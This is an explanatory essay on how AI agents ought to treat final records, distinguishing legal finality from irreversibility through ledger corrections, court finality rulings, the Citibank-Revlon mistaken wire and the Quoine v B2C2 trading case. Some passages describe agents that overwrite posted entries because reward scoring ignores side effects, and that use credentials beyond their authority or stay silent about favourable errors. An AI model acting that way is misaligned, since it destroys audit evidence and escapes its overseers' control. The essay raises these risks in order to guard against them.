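# How AI Agents Should Treat Closed Records, Signed Contracts and Settled Transactions

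## What makes a state final, and how finality differs from irreversibility

A state is final when law, contract or accepted practice lets only named parties reopen it, and only through a named procedure. Court judgments, signed contracts, settled payments and a company's closed books are all final in this sense. A state is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier one, whatever the rules permit. AI agents are AI models that act through software tools, for example by writing files, changing databases or sending payments. The distinction matters for them because they often have the password to a record they have no authority to reopen.

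Suppose a supplier's bookkeeper approves a customer invoice and posts it to the general ledger, the company's main book of account, as 1,000 instead of 100. A month later, an agent with access to the database finds the error. It can correct the customer's balance to 100 in two ways. It can overwrite the figure, as if the ledger had always read 100, or it can add a second entry of minus 900, with its own date and a reference to the first.

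Suppose, though, that a bank had meanwhile lent the supplier money against the total of its unpaid invoices and kept a copy of the ledger. If the supplier overwrote the entry, the bank's copy shows 1,000, the ledger shows 100, and nothing in the ledger explains the difference. A clerk may have mistyped, someone may have inflated the figure to get the loan and changed it afterwards, or the bank's copy may be corrupt. The bank can't tell which, and if the mistake was honest, the supplier's staff have lost the proof. If the supplier added a correcting entry instead, the bank finds 1,000, then minus 900 with a date and a reason, and can work out both what the ledger showed when it made the loan and what the customer really owed. The bank still lent against 900 that never existed, but it can find out what happened and decide whether it has a claim.

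Accounting software has long built in the second method. In North Carolina's state finance system, users must reverse an approved and posted transaction to change or remove it, according to the Office of the State Controller's *CM-30 Reversing a Journal Entry*. Microsoft's *How to* guide on journal postings describes posting an entry identical to the original but with the opposite sign, and then posting the correct entry. The invoice would become 1,000, minus 1,000 and plus 100. The reversal carries the original posting date, so rerunning the report for that month gives a different total, though the extra lines show why. In Sage Intacct, according to *Edit a journal entry*, users can edit a draft directly, and can either reverse a posted entry or delete and resubmit it. "Posted" therefore does not mean the same status in every system, and an agent that has learned one system's convention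 can misjudge another's.

### Four questions

To say how final a state is, one has to know who declares it final, when it becomes final, who may reopen it, and by what procedure. For the invoice, the person who approves and posts the entry declares it final, and it becomes final at posting. Accounting staff may reopen it with a reversing or correcting entry.

A few weeks later some of the answers change, because the company closes its books for the month. Oracle's *Reversing Journal Entries* describes how this works in one product. A user who approves an entry cannot assign it to a closed period, but may assign it to a period that is open but locked if their role includes permission to override period restrictions. If the chosen period closes before the entry is approved, the system posts the entry to a different period, which the company has designated in its settings. Finality therefore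 comes in steps, since fewer people may change an entry after the period closes, even though its row in the database is the same as when it was posted.

The questions are also useful for ruling finality out. If nobody can say who declared a record complete, it may simply be old.

### Powers, immunities and institutional facts

In 1913, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld defined terms that help describe who may reopen a closed matter. A person has a legal power when their voluntary act can change a legal relation. For example, an owner can transfer title to a buyer, and someone who receives an offer by post can form a contract by mailing an acceptance. A person whose legal relations someone else can change in this way has a liability, which here does not imply debt or fault. An immunity is freedom from another person's power, and the person who lacks that power has a disability.

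Hohfeld's example of an offer shows how finality can begin at a precise moment without any physical change to the land being sold. A offers B land worth 15,000 dollars for 10,000. Until B accepts, A may withdraw the offer, and B holds a power worth about 5,000 dollars. When B mails a letter of acceptance, A loses the power to withdraw. A could still destroy all the paperwork, but can no longer change the legal position alone.

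A state is final when almost nobody has the legal power to change it and the few who do must follow a set procedure. For example, a neighbour cannot sell a landowner's land, but a sheriff with a court order to sell it can. Similarly, a bookkeeper has no power to rewrite a posted invoice, but the company's financial controller may have the power to correct it.

Hohfeld's scheme describes legal relations but does not explain how a row of digits comes to have any. The philosopher John Searle worked on that problem, and argued in *Human Social Reality and Language* that much of social life has the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a twenty-euro note, and certain words from the right person count as adjourning a meeting. A pocket knife cuts because of its shape, but people can buy things with a banknote only because they collectively accept that it has a certain status.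 Searle calls this kind of function a status function. People create status functions by declaration, making something the case by representing it as being the case. Status functions bring rights, duties and authorisations, which give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want.

The formula can also be applied to its own results. In Searle's example, noises count as a sentence, the sentence as a promise, the promise as a legal contract, and the contract as a marriage. Similarly, for the invoice, a database row counts as a journal entry, an approved entry counts as posted, and after the close a posted entry counts as part of the month's accounts. None of these steps has to change the stored amount. A system may keep a status flag beside the amount, and that flag is good evidence that someone made the declaration, but changing the flag back does not undo the declaration.

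An edit to a bank's record counts as a deposit only if it was made in a way that the bank's rules recognise, and "in context C" states this condition in the formula. This is true even though, as Searle observes, most money has no physical existence beyond the bank's record of it, and a change in how much money a customer has consists entirely in a change to that record. A technician who types an extra zero into an account creates a false record of a deposit, which the bank can correct when it finds out. Until then other people may rely on the false figure, which is why unauthorised edits do harm even though they have no legal effect.

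Searle also allowed that a person or thing can gain a status without any prior rule. A group that keeps postponing decisions until Sally arrives has made Sally the boss, though no document gives her that role. A budget can become final in the same way, when a team stops editing it after a certain meeting and begins to copy figures out of it. From then on, a colleague who changes a cell has done something wrong. This is probably the hardest kind of finality for an agent to recognise, because the agent has no rule to look up and has to infer the status from how people use the document.

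### Final and irreversible compared

The two properties vary independently, as a table with an example in each cell shows.

| | An earlier state can still be restored | No earlier state can be restored |
|---|---|---|
| **Final** | A posted invoice. Anyone with database access can rewrite it; only accounting staff may correct it, by a new entry. | A confirmed transfer on a public blockchain that pays off a debt. The debt has ended, and the payer cannot call the money back. |
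| **Not final** | A draft invoice with a saved copy. The author may change it freely and can go back. | A deleted draft with no copy. Nobody had declared it finished, and nobody can recover it. |

A designer who thinks only about irreversibility will safeguard blockchain transfers and the deletion of drafts but not posted invoices, because a database administrator could undo a change to an invoice in seconds.

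*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposal for the software that runs an agent and executes its actions, shows how this happens. It defines an effect as reversible if the software holds a recent snapshot of the object and can return it to its prior state without outside coordination, and as irreversible if the software cannot undo the effect alone. Sending an email, issuing a blockchain transaction and deleting a file from a remote store outside the software's control are irreversible, so they go through a stricter sequence of steps. Reversible actions pass through a buffer that commits them or rolls them back. This definition sensibly separates emails from file edits, but it also makes overwriting the posted invoice reversible as long as a snapshot exists, so the overwrite skips the stricter steps.

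The formal version of the idea gives a stranger result. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if there is a second action, written *a*⁻¹, such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id.

An action *a* is reversible if a second action, *a*⁻¹, returns the world to how it was. Suppose *a* overwrites 1,000 with 100. If the agent has kept the old figure, it can write 1,000 back, so *a* is reversible. Now suppose *c* instead corrects the figure by adding an entry of minus 900 to an append-only ledger, where users can add entries but cannot change or remove existing ones unnoticed. A further entry of plus 900 restores the balance, but the ledger then has three lines instead of one, so *c* has no inverse. Anyone who used reversibility as the test for permission would therefore steer an agent towards the silent overwrite and away from the proper correction.

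The same work separates the agent's epistemic state (its context and beliefs, which software can always roll back by truncating the context) from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. The bank's belief that the customer owed 1,000 is part of the world, and so is the loan. Once someone has relied on the changed figure, even the overwrite cannot be fully reversed, because writing 1,000 back into the row does not undo what people did in the meantime based on the 100. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agent actions by how well one can recover from them, similarly notes that readers may still know what a deleted public message contained. It adds that recovery can itself do damage, since restoring a file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) concludes that designers should describe undo by its consequences as well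 as by the command. For example, reverting a local file does not retract a software release that has already gone out.

Some writers treat finality and irreversibility as the same thing. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, gives a single keystroke that executes a $500 million algorithmic trade as a case of "pure irreversibility". This is partly right, because prices move, other traders respond, and nobody can restore the market as it was a second earlier. But the trade itself is largely a set of records, and the people who keep them could enter opposite ones. The counterparty's contract prevents them from doing so. Calling that irreversibility hides the useful question of who could release the parties and how.

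### Why finality exists, and why it gives way

The invoice has already illustrated two reasons for finality. People need to act on a record without fear that it will later change, and an unaltered record is evidence of who knew what, and when. A third reason is that disputes have to end at some point. Court judgments illustrate these reasons well because judges must explain in writing why they will or will not reopen a case.

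In the UK Supreme Court's *AIC Ltd v Federal Airports Authority of Nigeria* (2022), the airports authority had lost an arbitration and owed AIC 48.13 million dollars plus interest. It was still contesting the award in Nigeria, and an English court agreed to wait if the authority provided a bank guarantee of around 24 million dollars. The authority missed the extended deadline, so the judge made an order allowing AIC to enforce the award. Later the same day, before the court had formally sealed the order, the authority produced the guarantee, and the judge set the order aside. The Court of Appeal restored it. AIC, which now had both the order and the guarantee, called on the guarantee, and the authority's bank paid in full.

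The UK Supreme Court held that the principle of finality applies as soon as a judge makes an order, and applies "in a more absolute way" once the court has sealed it. Before sealing, the same judge may still reconsider the order but must treat finality as a reason against changing it. After sealing, that court can reopen the order only by a few specific routes, such as the rule for correcting slips, and a dissatisfied party must otherwise appeal. Finality carries the most weight after a full trial and much less for interim orders, many of which expressly allow the parties to return to court.

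The court's reasons were partly about cost, since litigation cannot be quick or proportionate if the losing side treats the first hearing as a rehearsal, and partly about the winner, who should not have to worry that something will turn up to take the victory away. In an earlier family case, the court had also considered whether a party had relied on the decision to their detriment. The judge had first found that a father had injured a child, then concluded before the order was sealed that it could have been either parent. Finality weighed less there than it would between two companies, and the Supreme Court let the change of mind stand because no judge should have to decide where a child will live on a basis that the judge believes to be false.

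In AIC's case, the UK Supreme Court set the enforcement order aside because AIC had received a windfall that nobody intended, but let AIC keep the money it had already collected under the guarantee. Even a successful reopening may leave in place some of what people did in the meantime.

Fraud is the strongest ground for an exception. In another British case, *Takhar v Gracefield*, a woman who had lost a property dispute said that her opponents had won by fraud. Civil Litigation Brief's *A Second Action to Set Aside an Earlier Judgment Obtained by Fraud* (2019) quotes the court's description of the appeal as a "bare-knuckle fight" between the principle that fraud unravels all and the principle that litigation must end. The court gave priority to the first principle. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2019) reports that someone applying to set aside a judgment for fraud need not show that reasonable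 diligence would have failed to uncover the fraud before the first trial.

American federal courts are stricter about time. Their Rule 60 allows one year for motions based on mistake, new evidence or fraud. It also allows relief for any other reason that justifies it, but the US Supreme Court's *BLOM Bank SAL v. Honickman et al* (2025) limits that ground to extraordinary circumstances. The plaintiffs had turned down several chances to amend their complaint, then asked for another after they lost on appeal. The court refused, and repeated an older warning that "free, calculated, deliberate choices" do not justify relief.

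In *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026), the US Supreme Court held that even a party who alleges a judgment is void must ask to have it set aside within a reasonable time. A bankrupt supplier had sued a customer over $50,000 in unpaid bills and won by default in 2015, allegedly without delivering the court papers properly. If so, the judgment may have been void from the start. The customer received a letter about the judgment in 2016 but moved to set it aside only after a marshal seized money from its bank account in 2021. The court accepted that the passage of time does not cure the defect, but said the same is true of most legal errors, and the rules limit the time for raising those too. An agent that finds a flaw in a closed record is in a comparable position. Even if the flaw could invalidate the record, the agent still has to take it to someone with the authority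 to consider it.

Clerical mistakes, such as an extra zero on an invoice, are the easiest to correct. An older wording of Rule 60, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, lets the court correct such mistakes in a judgment at any time and on its own initiative. The rule gives this power to the court, and a clerk does not gain it by having the file open.

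Private information requires a different sort of exception. If someone has typed a patient's diagnosis into an invoice description, a correcting entry does not help, because the diagnosis is still readable. The right remedy may be to remove or mask the text, and statutes on particular kinds of record determine who may do so.

### Agents, tool calls and permission

An agent's model acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that name a function and its inputs, such as "write 100 into this row". Software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a human grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the customer's balance comes to 100, overwriting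 the old entry earns the same reward as adding a correcting entry. Training then does not favour the correction unless the developer adds something to the score, such as a penalty for side effects, meaning changes that the task did not call for.

Access controls do not close this gap, because they typically settle only whether an account may write to a table. An agent that prepares invoices needs that permission for its drafts, and the same permission may let it write to posted entries in that table. Long before computers, Hohfeld warned against confusing a legal power with the physical ability to do the acts that exercise it, or with the privilege of doing them. A landowner who has promised Y not to sell to Z still has the legal power to sell to Z but not the privilege, so the sale transfers the land and breaks the promise. For an agent, the password provides the physical ability. The agent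 has legal power if its entry binds the company, and privilege if its instructions and the company's rules allow it to make the entry. A successful tool call is evidence of physical ability, but little evidence of legal power or privilege.

The three do not always go together. An agent with payment credentials may send money that its instructions told it to hold, and the payment may still bind the company. Or an agent may find a real error that it has no authority to correct, in which case it can still draft the entry of minus 900, attach the evidence, and send both to the person authorised to post it. People outside the company also need a way to get errors corrected, since the customer with the bill for 1,000 may have been the first to notice the mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that an organisation should state who reviews a challenge to an agent's action, what evidence it keeps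 and what remedies it offers, and that a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

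## A mistaken payment: Citibank and the Revlon lenders

A bank that has paid out the wrong amount can't fix the mistake just by posting a correcting entry in its own ledger, because the money is now in someone else's account. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about 7.8 million dollars of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but also sent them about 894 million dollars of principal. Some lenders returned the principal, but others kept about 500 million dollars. In February 2021, a federal trial court in New York ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022.

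### How the money left the bank

In 2016 Revlon borrowed 1.8 billion dollars from a group of lenders, and it did not have to repay the loan until September 2023. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the trouble began when five of the lenders swapped their share of the loan for a share in a newer one. Revlon owed those five the interest that had built up so far, and for convenience it decided to pay the other lenders interest on the same day.

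Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which triggered interest payments to every lender. Staff then had to divert the principal into a "wash account", an internal account for entries that involve no cash, and rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders.

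Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless the user overrode that default. According to Citibank's manual, the user had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. The employee who set up the payment filled in only PRINCIPAL. Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction: the employee who entered it, a second who checked it, and a senior manager. "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash," the manager wrote. The review missed the mistake because all three believed that the one field was enough and none of them compared the entry with the manual.

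Before releasing the payment, Flexcube displayed one more warning, "Funds will be sent out of the bank", with a yes-or-no prompt to continue. The message did not include an amount, and the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the checker clicked yes. That evening, an employee filed screenshots that listed both $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal as paid, but assumed that the principal had gone to the wash account.

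The checker found the discrepancy at about nine the next morning, in a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. Staff first blamed the software, then worked out later that day that they had missed two fields. At about 2:25 p.m. Citibank began sending recall notices. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, but ten managers acting for another 126 lenders refused to return the money.

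Those ten had a strong commercial reason to refuse, because the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar and Citibank had just paid them in full. All but one had also recently authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank, alleging that they had improperly stripped the loan of its collateral and that Revlon was insolvent by as much as 1.71 billion dollars. Citibank began suing for its money on 17 August, and the trial court froze the funds while it heard the case.

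### Why the trial court let the lenders keep it

In New York, someone who receives money by mistake must normally return it, no matter how careless the payer was. The usual exception is for a recipient who relied on the payment in a way that would make a refund unjust, for example by spending money they would otherwise have saved.

The lenders relied on a different exception, discharge for value, which applies when a third party pays off a debt by mistake. The creditor may keep the money if it made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake, and it doesn't have to show that it relied on the payment. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of US law, set out the rule in 1937. The idea is that the creditor has already given value, here by lending the money, and so resembles someone who buys goods in good faith from a seller who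 turns out not to own them.

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, adopted the rule for wire transfers in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International* (1991). Spedley, an Australian company, told its bank, Security Pacific, to wire about $1.97 million to a lender, Banque Worms. A few hours later, Spedley told Security Pacific to stop that payment and send the money to a different bank. Security Pacific overlooked the second message and paid Banque Worms, then paid the other bank that afternoon. Spedley went into liquidation before Security Pacific could recover the money from it.

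The court let Banque Worms keep the payment even though the bank had not relied on it. It drew on the policy of speed, certainty and finality behind Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the statute on wire transfers that New York had recently adopted. The court wrote that a recipient who is entitled to the money and doesn't know of any error should be able to treat the transfer as "a final and complete transaction, not subject to revocation".

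Judge Jesse Furman applied this precedent to the Revlon lenders after a trial. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, so Furman thought it reasonable to assume the payment was a repayment. An error of nearly a billion dollars by one of the world's most sophisticated banks seemed less likely. Citibank's own statements to the lenders could also support this reading, because they described the interest as "due", which would have been true on that date only if Revlon was also repaying principal.

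Furman also considered how an insolvent company could have raised the money. Revlon had paid off hundreds of millions of dollars of other debt that May, and its owner, the billionaire Ronald Perelman, had a reputation for rescuing it. Some of the managers had checked that several of their clients had been repaid in full, and Furman held that this was enough inquiry if the law required any.

### Why the appeals court reversed

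The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit gave two reasons, either of which would have defeated the defence. The simpler reason was that Revlon did not yet owe the principal. Banque Worms was "entitled" to its money because its loan was payable and it had demanded repayment, but the Revlon lenders could not demand repayment for another three years. As far as the reports showed, the debt was already payable in every New York precedent that the *Banque Worms* court relied on. Repayment at face value also gave the lenders a windfall, while returning the money would leave them with the loan they had agreed to make.

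The other reason was that the lenders had notice of the mistake. They had not actually known of it, and six of the ten managers first heard about the principal from Citibank's recall notice. But New York law treats people as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, if the facts they had would have led a prudent person to inquire. A mistake has to be more than a bare possibility, but it need not be more likely than not.

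The appeals court found four warning signs. The lenders had received no notice of an early repayment, although the loan contract required Revlon to give three business days' notice and Citibank to pass it on promptly. They believed Revlon was deeply insolvent. Revlon could have bought back part of the loan far more cheaply on the open market. Four days before the payment, it had also made an elaborate offer to other creditors to avoid having to repay this loan early. The matching amounts did not explain any of this. A prudent investor would have telephoned Citibank, and Citibank would have said the payment was a mistake.

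This part of the reasoning is harder to accept than the part about the due date. The judges acknowledged that the real lenders had nothing to gain by telephoning. If they learned that the payment was a mistake, they would have the same insolvent borrower as before, whereas they might keep the money if they didn't ask. To apply the test, the court had to imagine a recipient who had the same information but could avoid a loss by asking. The court therefore treated the lenders as knowing what a more cautious person would have found out.

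The lenders appealed to finality against both reasons. They argued that if the defence covered only debts that were already due, a creditor who was repaid early could not be sure of keeping the money. The court replied that *Banque Worms* had not ranked finality above every other value, since the defence fails when a recipient lies or has notice of the mistake. The lenders also argued that the phrase "a final and complete transaction" ruled out a duty to inquire. The court answered that the earlier judges had not needed to discuss notice, because the bank in that case had no reason to suspect a mistake, and that the lenders' reading would abolish the notice requirement.

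Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the main opinion, raised a further doubt, speaking only for himself. Discharge for value covers a payment made to discharge a debt, but Citibank had not intended to discharge Revlon's debt or to send any principal. It sent the principal because it had failed to fill in two fields. On this view, the transfer was real but never counted as a repayment. The lawyers had not argued the point, and the court did not need to decide it.

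### When a payment becomes final

Under Article 4A, a wire transfer is a chain of payment orders. The payer sends an order to its bank, which sends another to the recipient's bank, sometimes through other banks. An intermediate bank accepts an order by carrying it out. The recipient's bank generally accepts the order when it pays the recipient, tells the recipient the money has arrived, or itself receives the money, whichever comes first. Once it accepts, it owes the recipient the money.

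A sender can cancel a payment order if the cancellation reaches the bank in time for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. After acceptance, the bank has to agree, unless the rules of the payment system let the sender cancel without its agreement. If the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the sender can cancel, even with that bank's agreement, only if the payment was unauthorised or resulted from certain mistakes, such as a duplicate order, the wrong recipient or too large an amount.

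The stages of a wire transfer, with Citibank's payment alongside, look like this:

| Stage | Who can stop or recover the money | Citibank, August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructed:** the payer's bank has an order but has not acted on it. | The payer, if its cancellation arrives in time. | Until about 6 p.m. on 11 August, any of the three reviewers could have stopped the payment. |
| **Accepted:** the payer's bank has sent its own order onward. | The payer's bank, if it agrees to help and can still cancel the onward order. | Citibank sent the wires that evening, using its own money for the principal. |
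| **Settled:** the recipient's bank has the money and owes it to the recipient. | The recipient's bank, if it consents and the case is one in which Article 4A allows cancellation. | By the next morning, the lenders had the principal. |
| **Disputed:** the payer has asked for the money back. | The recipient, by returning it, or a court, by ordering its return. | Recall notices recovered about 385 million dollars. Citibank sued for the rest. |

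The second and third stages can be seconds apart, so an agent should not count on having time to cancel between them.

International standards deal mainly with the third stage. Global committees of central banks and securities regulators published the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* in 2012 for the systems that banks use to pay each other and exchange securities. Under Principle 8, such a system should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day payment is due, and sooner where necessary. Its rules should state when settlement becomes final and when a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled instruction.

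The EU's Settlement Finality Directive, adopted in 1998, is meant to keep one bank's failure from spreading to others. Without it, a liquidator might try to take back payments that a failed bank had made earlier the same day, after the recipients had used the money to pay other banks. Under the directive, orders that enter a designated system before insolvency proceedings open generally remain binding, and participants cannot revoke them after the point set by the system's rules. Its preamble still allows claims to recover money after fraud or a technical error, as long as nobody revokes the order inside the system.

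The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would replace the directive, which countries have written into national law in different ways, with a regulation that would apply directly in all member states. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted a proposal for a regulation on settlement finality*, the new text would harmonise how systems determine the moment of finality.

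The proposal is not yet law. Member governments agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026). The European Parliament's economic committee backed the package in December, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the 1998 directive applies in the meantime.

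Card payments are much easier to reverse. A cardholder who never received the goods, or never authorised the purchase, can complain to the bank that issued the card. That bank can take the money back through the card network (a chargeback), and the merchant's bank normally recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery receipt. Time limits depend on the network and the type of complaint, but around 120 days is common. A merchant's agent that sees "paid" beside a card order should therefore treat the money as less secure than a settled wire.

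### Revoking a payment and owing it back

A recipient can owe money back even if the sender cannot revoke the transfer. Once its wires had settled, Citibank could not revoke them without help from the recipients' side, but the appeals court held that it could still claim the money. The lenders would repay it through new transfers, and the original wires would stay on record, much as the wrong invoice stays in the ledger after a correcting entry.

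In *Banque Worms*, by contrast, the recipient's bank, BankAmerica, agreed to send the money back the next day in exchange for a promise that Security Pacific would cover any loss. But Banque Worms refused to let BankAmerica debit its account, sued, and won. It was still entitled to the money even though the transfer had been reversed in practice.

In a New York case summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, TD Bank, the recipient's bank, agreed to cancel a transfer that the sender had not authorised. Evidence of this was enough, unless rebutted, to show that the cancellation was effective. But under Article 4A, TD Bank's right to take the money back from its customer still depended on the law of mistake and restitution, and so on discharge for value. Similarly, a buyer who wins a chargeback may still owe the merchant for the goods, because the card network decides only who keeps the card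 payment.

An agent that confuses these questions might tell a client that money can't be recovered because the wire has settled, even though the client has a strong claim to a refund. It might also conclude that a recipient had no right to a payment because a bank is willing to reverse it.

### What agents on each side should have done

Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Automation might have helped, but only if it checked something the three reviewers had not. Three copies of the same AI model would probably have approved the payment too if they had all been told that the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

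An agent preparing this payment should look up the override procedure in the manual and work out how much money ought to leave the bank. The correct amount was about 7.8 million dollars, but the transaction as entered would send about 902 million. If Flexcube cannot show the outgoing total before release, the agent should stop and ask someone who can find out. Better still, the bank could set a limit in the wire system, outside the agent's control, to block any transfer far above the expected interest unless it has separate approval. To avoid the error in *Banque Worms*, the agent should also check for a later message cancelling the payment immediately before releasing it.

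Once the money had gone, the agent's first job would be to alert the people who could ask for it back. Citibank's staff confirmed the error before 10 a.m. but spent part of the day working out what had gone wrong with the software, and sent the first recall notices more than four hours after confirming the error. I don't think the delay decided this case, since the warning signs were there from the start. But a delay could matter a great deal if a recipient spends the money in the meantime and can then argue that a refund would be unjust. The agent should also keep the original entries and screenshots, because the bank will need them to prove the mistake.

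An agent at a receiving firm could have spotted the problem by comparing the payment with Citibank's statement, which listed only interest. A fund administrator at one of the firms noticed this and wrote to management in surprise, but none of the ten firms called Citibank or Revlon. The agent should have set the money aside, left the loan on the books as unpaid, and asked a person to call Citibank on a number the firm already had. A fraudster could also send an urgent message asking for money back, so an agent should not rely on the recall notice alone when deciding where to wire funds.

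The agent also should not have decided alone whether the lenders could keep the money. Experienced judges disagreed about that, and the managers owed duties to their clients as well as to Citibank. The agent's job was to find out whether the payment was a mistake, preserve the funds, and refer the question to the firm's lawyers.

A typical agent might not do this by default. If its developers trained it only to maximise the client's returns, it would have the same incentive as the lenders not to make the call. Its instructions would need to require it to ask about any unexpected payment that doesn't match the paperwork, including when the error favours the client.

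## Algorithmic trades reversed after the fact: Quoine v B2C2

Unlike Citibank, Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, could reverse transactions without other people's help, because it kept the accounts of everyone who traded there. In April 2017, a fault on the exchange led a program run by B2C2, a trading firm, to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its own terms made filled orders irreversible. B2C2 sued and won in 2019. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld most of that result, with one of the five judges dissenting.

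### How the trades happened

Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, so it constantly posted offers to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. A program called Quoter set the prices of these offers using data from other exchanges. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped posting offers. No alert went out, because the setting for such alerts was off.

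Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining offers. Late on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it, and automatically began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, whose program normally calculated prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the program, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so it could keep running when there were too few offers. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had not checked the customer's balance.

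Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6:15: "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the entries in both sides' accounts.

### Why Quoine could not simply cancel

Under Quoine's terms, once the exchange had filled an order and notified the user, "such an action is irreversible". This clause made the trades legally final, even though Quoine could reverse them in its own database and did so within a day. Quoine argued that the clause bound only users, but the court found no such limit in the wording, and the sentences on either side dealt with Quoine's own liability. The court also refused to read an unwritten right to cancel abnormal trades into the terms, because it would contradict this clause.

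Quoine then pointed to a risk statement it had posted on its website a month before the trades, which said that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". Quoine's terms let it change them without notice, but the court held that users still needed a reasonable way to find out about a change, and nobody would expect to find one in a list of risks. The court also read the statement as covering only prices that the system had got wrong, such as one that differed from what the user had entered, because a broader reading would let Quoine cancel any trade it thought unreasonable. Some other exchanges had clear clauses on abnormal trades, and Quoine added one in September 2017.

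### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that its two customers had traded by mistake. In Singapore, if one party is mistaken about a basic term and the other actually knows it, the contract is void, meaning it never existed. If the other party only ought to have known, but also behaved unconscionably, the contract may be voidable, meaning it stands until the mistaken party gets it set aside. In an earlier case, a website listed printers worth 3,854 dollars for 66 dollars, and buyers who realised the price was a mistake and ordered hundreds could not enforce the sale.

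B2C2's case was harder because nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over. The majority first held that the contracts had formed when one program accepted the other's offer. It didn't matter that no person knew at the time, because both sides had chosen to trade through programs.

The majority then held that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their belief that the exchange would work properly concerned the circumstances of the trade and not its terms. The software had offered to buy at the best available price, and it did. The court compared this with an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought oats he believed were old. Such a buyer must take the oats even if the seller notices the error, unless the seller promised old oats or knows that the buyer thinks he did.

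Even assuming a relevant mistake, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input and could do only what Boonen had written it to do. The court therefore examined what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contract. A trader who discovers a problem in the meantime and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having designed the program innocently.

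The question was whether Boonen knew or should have known, when he set the fallback price, that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. The evidence suggested otherwise. Boonen had twice lowered the price, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He chose it mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. His email came too late to prove what he knew beforehand, and someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown would be unlikely to report it.

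The majority's best argument is that the traders, by letting programs deal for them, had given up the chance to look at each price and had not bargained for a right to review the trades later. A court that released them because the price was unreasonable would be adding that right after the event. B2C2 had also relied on the trades to some extent, since its software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

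### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about a term. He would still have allowed the reversal under equity, the part of the law that gives courts more flexibility to prevent unjust results. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Nothing in the wider market could explain a price 250 times too high, so it could only have come from a serious malfunction. Boonen's email showed that he had realized this at once.

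Mance's best argument was that the majority's test examined knowledge at the wrong time. When people negotiate a contract, a court considers what they knew about the market at that moment. Under the majority's test, the court instead considers what a programmer believed months earlier, when the program had to cover every market that might arise. Boonen could have had the necessary knowledge only if he had foreseen this particular breakdown, or had believed that every trade at the fallback price would be a mistake. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and using one should not commit its owner to an obvious malfunction. He did not think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, because the same trades could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

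Mance wanted the trades to be voidable rather than void, so that a court could refuse to undo them if an innocent buyer had since acquired the coins. His result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But his test would be harder to apply to a price twice the market rate. An exchange that wants protection against such trades can also write it into its terms, as Quoine later did.

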